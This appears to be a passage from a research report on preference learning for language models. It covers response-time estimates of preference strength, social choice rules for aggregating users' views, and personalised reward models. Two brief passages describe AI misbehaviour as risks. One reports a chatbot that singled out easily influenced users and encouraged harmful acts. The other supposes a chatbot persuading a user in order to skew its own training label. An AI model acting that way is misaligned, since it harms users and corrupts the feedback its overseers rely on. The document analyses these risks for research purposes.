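Echenique and colleagues instead infer how strongly people feel from how long they take to choose. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which a person's leaning fluctuates at random as they take in evidence, but drifts towards the response they prefer. The person chooses when their leaning reaches a threshold, $b$ for one response or $-b$ for the other. The speed of the drift, $v$, is the difference in utility between the two responses.

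If one ignores the timing, the probability of choosing the first response is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The average time to decide is

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv).$$

With $b = 0.5$, users who lose 3 points from A would take about two thirds as long as users who gain 1. The method gives each choice a weight that depends on how long it took, and calculates these weights so that the weighted choices average out to the mean utility difference. In the grant example, the estimate would approach −0.6 as the number of users grew, even if each anonymous user gave only one label.

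This guarantee requires everyone to have the same threshold, which is also the assumption that allows preference strength to be compared between people. Choices alone reveal only the product of the threshold $b$ and preference strength $v$, so a cautious person with a weak preference looks the same as a hasty person with a strong one. Response times can separate the two only if people's thresholds are known. If thresholds differ, the method's estimate converges to the lowest in the population. Students who think carefully about the grant because so much depends on it could then appear to care little about it.

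Reading time causes a similar problem. The researchers show how to correct for a fixed delay before people start weighing the responses, but not for one that varies unpredictably. With informed labels, the time each rater spends on the simulated outcomes would probably vary a lot.

In simulated data that followed the model, estimates that used response times kept improving with more data, while those from standard training stopped improving before they reached the right answer. The researchers also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one up to a year later. They calculated each person's preferences separately and took the average as the target. The direction of the response-time estimate was within about 4 degrees of the target, compared with 6 or 7 degrees for standard training, so both were close. None of the tests used AI responses, for which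 standard datasets don't yet record response times.

### Four rules for one model

A developer with a perfect estimate of everyone's utility would still have to decide how to use it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every objective for learning from preferences contains a rule for collective decisions, whether or not the developer chose it deliberately. The developer needs such a rule unless different users get different models.

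The next table shows the grant example in utility levels instead of differences. It also replaces C with response D, which mentions the grant in one sentence.

| Response | 60 high-income users | 40 low-income users | Average | Worse-off group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (no grant) | 3 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| B (full explanation) | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| D (brief mention) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

*Majority rule* chooses A, which 60 users prefer to either alternative. Its great advantage is that it doesn't require comparing gains between people. It also gives users no reason to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if utility is a weighted sum of features and a model settles each choice between two responses by a vote, no one can benefit from misreporting their preferences. But under majority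 rule the 40 low-income students get nothing, and they may also lose the vote on loans, part-time work and cheap housing. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that a model may be fundamentally unsuitable for users who keep disagreeing with the majority.

*Average utility* selects B, because the students who need the grant gain more than the others lose. The strongest argument for this rule is that it can protect a minority that would lose the vote, but it can also sacrifice a smaller minority. Aisha, the invented 17-year-old recovering from anorexia, asks how to lose weight. If 98 users gain 1 point each from an ordinary diet plan and two users like her lose 40 points each, the average effect is still +0.18, so the model gives everyone the plan. People also have a reason to exaggerate how much they care if the developer asks them.

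*Protecting the worst-off group* would give Aisha the cautious response, however few users are like her. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) names MaxMin-RLHF as a method that makes this kind of choice explicit, but cautions that some work in this area is still at the preprint stage. The rule is most attractive when a mistake could cause serious harm that small benefits to others can't offset, but it depends on the developer knowing which groups to check.

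The worst-off group may also be the majority. In the table, the 60 high-income users are the worse-off group under B, so the rule chooses D, which gives each of them 0.2 points more and each of the 40 low-income students 0.8 points less. Wojtowicz and colleagues offer a more flexible version, which maximises average utility subject to a limit on how badly any person or group can do. The developer still has to pick that limit, and a minimum of 1 point per group leads to B, while a minimum of 2.1 leads to D.

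*Keeping the distribution of views* means recording that users split 60–40 between responses A and B, and making the model reflect that split. For example, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the share of people who prefer each response as the target for an AI judge. The model could then answer with A 60% of the time and B 40%. Wojtowicz and colleagues study this as "random dictatorship", because it is equivalent to picking a person at random and following their preference. They prove that nobody gains by misreporting their preference and that a single model can produce the same expected results.

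This suits questions on which people reasonably disagree and either answer does little harm, such as which of two novels to read first. It works badly when a user needs a particular answer. The 40 low-income students would average 1.2 points, compared with 3 if everyone got B, and a group that makes up 2% of users would get the response it needs 2% of the time. The shares also leave out how much each response matters to people, so the developer can't use them alone to apply average utility later.

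### What more information changes

Information can change the numbers in the table. A student who assumed their family earned too much for the grant might discover that they qualify, and would then prefer B. Seeing the outcomes could also help people judge how much they could lose. In some cases the disagreement might disappear, and all four rules would recommend the same response.

But the table already assumes that everyone knows the facts, and the rules still give four different results. Liang and colleagues' limit result for hindsight simulation doesn't show which rule to use either, because it concerns only how close each label is to that rater's own informed choice. If 60 informed raters prefer A and 40 prefer B, a longer simulation makes the estimate of that split more reliable, but it doesn't provide a reason to follow the majority or the average.

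Better information could even make standard training less favourable to the minority. With $\beta = 1$, A got 45.8% of the votes and the reward model scored B higher. If seeing the outcomes made people choose more consistently, so that $\beta$ rose to 2, A would get 53% and the reward model would score A higher. The ranking changes once high-income users pick A about 83% of the time. They would mistakenly vote for B less often, while low-income students already chose B almost every time and so could add few votes. The chatbot would then stop mentioning the grant, even though nobody's interests had changed.

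## Personalised labels and the errors in a person's own ratings

A developer who gives different users different answers no longer has to choose between the student who needs to read about the grant and the one who doesn't. But the developer then has to learn what each user wants, and the most convenient source is that user's own ratings. For someone with unusual tastes, a label based on those ratings can be much better than one meant for everybody. It can also be worse, because the ratings reflect the person's mistakes as well as their tastes.

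### How a personalised reward model works

A reward model first turns the prompt and the response into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and then calculates a score from it. A personalised reward model adds a second score that depends on the user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, use this version:

$$r_u(x,y) = \underbrace{e(x,y)^\top V\bar a}_{\text{shared}} + \underbrace{e(x,y)^\top V\delta_u}_{\text{personal}}$$

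Here $e(x,y)$ is the embedding of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The matrix $V$ reduces it to a few qualities users might care about. The vector $\bar a$ contains the weights users in general give these qualities, and $\delta_u$ is the difference between user $u$'s weights and the general ones.

Suppose the two qualities are detail and warmth, with shared weights of 1 and 0.5. Dana likes detail more than most people do and finds warmth irritating, so her personal weights are +0.5 and −1. If one response is 2 points warmer than another and equally detailed, its shared score is 1 point higher, but its score for Dana is 1 point lower. (In a real model, the qualities rarely correspond to anything as easy to name as warmth.)

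Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit the shared weights to everyone's labels and the personal weights to one user's labels. It also penalises large personal weights. Without this penalty, a model with only a few labels from Dana could treat every careless click as a real preference.

### Combining a few ratings with the group average

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with numerical ratings. Let $\mu$ be the group's average informed rating for a certain kind of response, and suppose one member of the group gives $n$ ratings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ to responses of that kind, with average $\bar x$. The best personal term $\delta$ minimises

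$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \mu - \delta)^2 + \lambda\delta^2,$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The solution is $\delta = w(\bar x - \mu)$ with $w = n/(n+\lambda)$, so the personalised estimate is a weighted average, $(1-w)\mu + w\bar x$. With $\lambda = 4$, four ratings get a weight of 0.5 and 36 ratings get 0.9.

To find the error, let $d$ now stand for the person's taste deviation, which is how far their informed preference lies from the group average. Let $b$ be the bias in their ratings, and let each rating also contain independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The average rating is then $\bar x = \mu + d + b + \bar\varepsilon$, where the average noise $\bar\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting the informed preference, $\mu + d$, from the personalised estimate leaves

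$$wb - (1-w)d + w\bar\varepsilon.$$

The noise averages out to zero, so squaring this and taking the expected value gives

$$\text{expected squared error} = \big(wb - (1-w)d\big)^2 + \frac{w^2\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Aisha, who is recovering from anorexia, and another user both ask how to lose weight. If they knew the consequences, both would rate a response that first asks about eating disorders 1 point higher than the group does, so $d = 1$. Each has given four ratings with a noise variance of 4. The other user's ratings are unbiased, but Aisha wants a diet plan now, so she rates that response 2 points lower than she would if informed.

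| Basis of the label | Error if $b = 0$ | Error for Aisha ($b = -2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Group's informed label ($w = 0$) | 1 | 1 |
| Equal weights ($w = 0.5$) | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Own four ratings only ($w = 1$) | 1 | 5 |
| Unlimited ratings of their own ($w = 1$) | 0 | 4 |

Equal weights halve the error for the other user but make it two and a half times as large for Aisha. She should get a more cautious answer than the group's, but her ratings suggest a less cautious one. Whenever the bias in a person's ratings is larger than their taste's deviation from the group's and in the opposite direction, giving those ratings any weight makes the label worse. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise but not the bias.

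If ratings are unbiased, personalisation helps users more the further their tastes are from the group's. With the same noise and equal weights, the personalised label for someone with a taste deviation of 3 has an error of 2.5, compared with 9 for the group label. For someone whose tastes match the group's exactly, the error rises from 0 to 0.25, because the personalised label includes some of the noise in their ratings.

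A developer doesn't know $d$ or $b$ for each user and has to choose $w$ from how much users vary. If taste deviations and biases are unrelated, the best weight is

$$w = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d^2]}{\mathbb{E}[d^2] + \mathbb{E}[b^2] + \sigma^2/n}.$$

When all three terms are 1, the best weight is 1/3, which reduces the average error from 1 to 0.67. But a developer can learn from the ratings only that stable differences between users have a variance of 2. A developer who assumes that all of this variance is taste will choose a weight of 2/3, and the average error will be 1, the same as with no personalisation.

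### Why ratings cannot separate taste from bias

Aisha's ratings of the cautious response average 1 point below the group's informed rating. Her taste deviation $d$ could be +1 with a bias $b$ of −2, or −1 with no bias, or 0 with a bias of −1. These explanations lead to different labels, but they predict the same ratings, however many she gives, because ratings depend only on the sum $d + b$.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, isn't enough to infer a person's preferences from their behaviour. They treat behaviour as the product of two unknowns, a set of preferences and a way of turning preferences into choices. Someone who always picks the diet plan may want it and choose perfectly, may want to avoid it and always choose the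 opposite of what they want, or may have no preferences and act out of habit.

The second and third explanations are not much more complicated than the first, although they sound absurd. A few extra instructions can turn a short program that describes a perfect chooser into one that describes a chooser who is always wrong, by reversing both the preferences and the choices. Favouring simpler explanations therefore can't rule out ones that would lead a developer to do real harm.

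Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, because we can't learn this from observing behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. For example, most of us would trust Aisha's judgement more once she knew how each response would affect her recovery. The idea of an informed preference already includes the assumption that knowing the effects improves judgement, so a developer who adopts it can look for evidence that uninformed ratings don't provide.

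### Outcomes, repeated judgements and regret

The most useful evidence is a second rating from the same person after they learn the outcome. Suppose Aisha rates four responses knowing how each would turn out for her, and this removes her bias. With equal weights, the error is 0.5, compared with 2.25 for unlimited immediate ratings at the same weight. The average difference between her immediate and informed ratings also estimates her bias. A developer could subtract that estimate from her ratings of similar responses with unknown outcomes, provided her bias is similar there.

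Repeated judgements without new information have the narrower use of showing how much of a rating is noise, which helps a developer choose $w$. They don't distinguish a stable bias from a taste, since both repeat equally reliably. Repeated judgements are more informative when the conditions change. If Aisha prefers the diet plan on days when she feels bad about her weight and the cautious response on other days, at least one of the judgements doesn't match her informed preference, unless what is good for her changes from day to day. Deciding which judgement to trust still requires an assumption.

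Regret suggests that someone overestimated what they chose, but people can also fail to regret a mistake or regret a sensible choice. The customer who bought the \$950 dishwasher had no reason to regret it without knowing about the cheaper one. The ratings from Claude.ai conversations suggest that people who still believe a falsehood may also feel no regret about what it led them to do. Someone who sensibly declines travel insurance, on the other hand, may regret it after falling ill on the trip.

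### No gain on two large datasets

It is also unclear how well current reward models can learn a person's tastes, even setting bias aside. Eldagla and colleagues tested their method on PRISM and Community Alignment, two datasets that record who gave each label. PRISM contains conversations about value-laden topics with participants from 75 countries. Community Alignment covers five countries, and they used 200 of its English-speaking users, who had a median of 225 labelled pairs each.

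On new pairs from Community Alignment, the original reward model picked the preferred response 64% of the time. The personalised model reached 67%, but all of the improvement came from the shared term. Setting every personal term to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Removing the penalty on personal terms did not help, and neither did using only people with at least 200 or 250 pairs.

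They also tried adding users the model had never seen. They kept the shared part fixed and learned only the personal weights:

| Labelled pairs from the new user | Accuracy with shared term only | Accuracy with personal term |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

The differences are about as large as the variation between runs, so they could be due to chance, but none favours personalisation. The error formula predicts this when noise is large compared with the differences in ratings that the model can detect.

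To check that their method could find personal preferences, Eldagla and colleagues invented 60 users with known tastes. Scores based on a user's own weights were about 40 percentage points more accurate than scores based on another user's. In a second check, they planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But the planted preference was strong, half the size of a typical difference between two real responses. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that the embeddings represent in another form.

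Some earlier evidence for personalisation came from a software error. Eldagla and colleagues found that the published code for LoRe, an earlier method they built on, stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected one as a list. This left stray brackets and quotation marks in the rejected responses, so the model could pick the preferred response about 98% of the time without any information about what users liked. Correcting the format reduced accuracy to about 59%.

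Separate models for groups of users have shown at most a slight gain. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) took 21 people who had compared summaries and divided them into two groups, each with similar preferences. The models for the two groups were accurate 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model. The study gives no margins of error and doesn't report the single model's accuracy for each group, so the difference may be due to chance.

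### A large gap on a purpose-built benchmark

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, reached a more encouraging conclusion about how much there is to gain. Their benchmark contains 2,830 questions on arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. For each question, an existing dataset lists about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered them and another that avoided them. A reward model is right if it scores the first response higher.

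Without information about the user, the most accurate model (also Gemini 3 Flash) was right 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Given the user's profile and the criteria, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap of more than 20 points to personal preferences that models can't infer from the responses alone.

That gap overstates what a developer could gain from a user's profile. The criteria are close to an answer key, since they determined how the responses were written. The profiles contained only the user's earlier questions and accounts of their circumstances, and adding them to the prompts of ordinary reward models usually reduced accuracy. A separate model trained to guess the criteria from the profile recovered the loss and often improved on the original results. Among models that Ma and colleagues trained for personalisation, adding information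 about the user raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with a larger base model but only 5 of 15 with a smaller one. No model given that information exceeded 71% accuracy.

The two responses differed in quality as well as in personal fit. Human raters gave the rejected responses good marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, but about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on a five-point scale than the chosen ones. This may partly explain why models given no information about the user did much better than chance.

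### Why the results differ

The two studies measured different things:

| | PRISM and Community Alignment | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | The one the user chose | The one that meets the user's criteria |
| Difference between responses | Not designed around the user's criteria | One follows the criteria, the other avoids them |
| Information about the user | Many earlier choices | One question and a profile |
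| Skill tested | Predicting later choices from earlier ones | Recognising what the user asked for |

Both results could be correct. If Dana wants to know how a novel treats grief, she will strongly prefer a response that covers it to one that avoids it. But two ordinary responses might both mention it briefly, and her choice between them might depend on small differences that she wouldn't judge the same way twice. Knowing her criteria would then be valuable, even though her past choices revealed little about them.

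Personalized RewardBench has only one question per user and no ratings from those users, so it can't test whether a model could learn the criteria from ratings. PRISM and Community Alignment can test that, but without repeated judgements it is hard to know how much of the remaining error any model could remove.

Neither study tests informed preferences. A personal term that predicted Aisha's later choices perfectly would still reproduce her bias. Her criteria might also leave out what matters most. For example, someone who asks for a diet plan may list quick results and cheap food but not the risk of relapse.

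### The case for learning personal preferences

Despite these difficulties, there is a serious argument for personalisation. Cristina Gârbacea's June 2026 position paper, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that disagreements with the majority add up. If 60% of users share the majority preference on each of formality, detail and style, and these preferences are unrelated, only about 22% share it on all three. Gârbacea also argues that people should be able to define their own values rather than have the values of data labellers imposed on them. As evidence that personalisation works, the paper cites gains of 15% to 30% on LaMP, a benchmark for tailoring text to a particular user.

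Gârbacea claims that personalisation helps users with minority tastes without making anyone else worse off. The error formula shows that this isn't guaranteed, since typical users can lose a little to noise and biased users can lose a lot. The paper does address several other objections:

- *Cost and data.* Separate models for billions of users would be too expensive, and most users provide few labels. Gârbacea replies that developers can store a small set of adjustments for each user, that one system has served thousands of these from a single processor, and that a few examples per user can be enough. The results for new users in Community Alignment count against the last point, at least for that method.
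- *Unstable preferences.* People's choices change with mood and wording. Gârbacea answers that tastes in style are fairly stable, and that better models can separate lasting preferences from temporary ones. This would reduce noise, but a lasting bias would look like a lasting preference.
- *Manipulation.* A system that knows what persuades someone can exploit it, or gradually change what they want. Gârbacea replies that a single model also manipulates people by pushing them towards majority views. That may be true, but it doesn't make the two risks equal. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, the chatbot singled out the most easily influenced users and encouraged them to do harmful things.
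- *Shared standards.* If every user gets a different model, it is harder to audit any of them. The proposed solution is "bounded personalization", in which models adapt their style and emphasis but keep the same standards of accuracy and safety.

According to the paper, style, tone and format are clearly suitable for personalisation, value-laden topics and vulnerable users require safeguards, and factual accuracy and safety-critical information must stay the same for everyone. Its reason is that personalisation is safest when it mainly affects the user and not other people.

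The formula suggests another reason for caution. Users can judge the tone of a response by reading it, so their ratings of tone probably contain little bias and should get a high weight. But they can't judge a diet's results by reading the plan, so Aisha's immediate ratings of her diet plan are a poor guide to her interests, even though the plan mainly affects her.

Safety advice also can't be identical for everyone, because users with a medical history like Aisha's need a different answer. A developer could let facts about a user change the safety advice but give no weight to that user's ratings of it.

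### Personalised hindsight simulation

In one paragraph on future work, Liang and colleagues suggest personalising the simulated outcomes themselves, by asking users about their preferences or inferring them from behaviour. They haven't tested this.

Their theory already allows users to have different preferences $\theta$. In their formula for hindsight value, a developer who is uncertain about the preferences of user $i$ could average over the possibilities:

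$$V_i = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\big[EU(s, z; \theta)\big],$$

where $Q_i$ gives the probability of each set of preferences, given what the developer knows about the user. Suppose a built-in dishwasher is worth 1 to someone fitting a new kitchen and −1 to a tenant who will soon move. If the developer is 80% sure that the user is a tenant, the value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Generic hindsight simulation would show only that the racks are adjustable, which is no help in choosing between the two.

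Simulating outcomes for one user requires information about the circumstances that affect them, such as Aisha's medical history, which users might not disclose. It also requires predicting what the user would do with the advice, since a diet plan has different consequences for someone who gives up after two days. Someone then has to judge the outcome, ideally the user, because simulated raters still represent individuals poorly.

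One simulated future is not enough to label a risky choice. Suppose an investment does slightly better than a savings account in 90 of 100 simulated futures but loses the user's house deposit in the other 10. If the user sees one future for each label, about 90% of the labels will favour the investment. A cautious user might reject it after seeing the whole range, and that rejection would be a better record of their informed preference.

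Personalisation can also bring back the problem that hindsight simulation is meant to solve. If the developer builds the user's profile from conversations with the chatbot, the chatbot can influence the profile, and through it the label. It could persuade a customer to say that resolution doesn't matter, and the simulation would then show the customer as happy with the wrong television. The profile should come from a source the chatbot being trained can't affect, such as a questionnaire completed beforehand.

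A first test could use real purchases of modest value that participants are free to return. Researchers would record each participant's circumstances, then randomly assign participants to choose between two product recommendations with no simulated outcome, a generic one, one based on their own circumstances, or one based on another participant's. The last condition matters because a detailed story may change people's choices even if it is about someone else. Everyone would then receive both products, use them for a few weeks, and say which recommendation had been better for them.

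Personalised simulation would be worthwhile if labels based on people's own circumstances matched these later judgements more often than labels from the other three conditions, and more often than the group's informed label. Asking some participants to judge again would show how much agreement is possible. If the true agreement rate rose from 70% to 75%, researchers would need about 1,250 participants in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would need roughly five times as many to test separately for the same improvement among the fifth of participants whose later judgement differs from the majority's.
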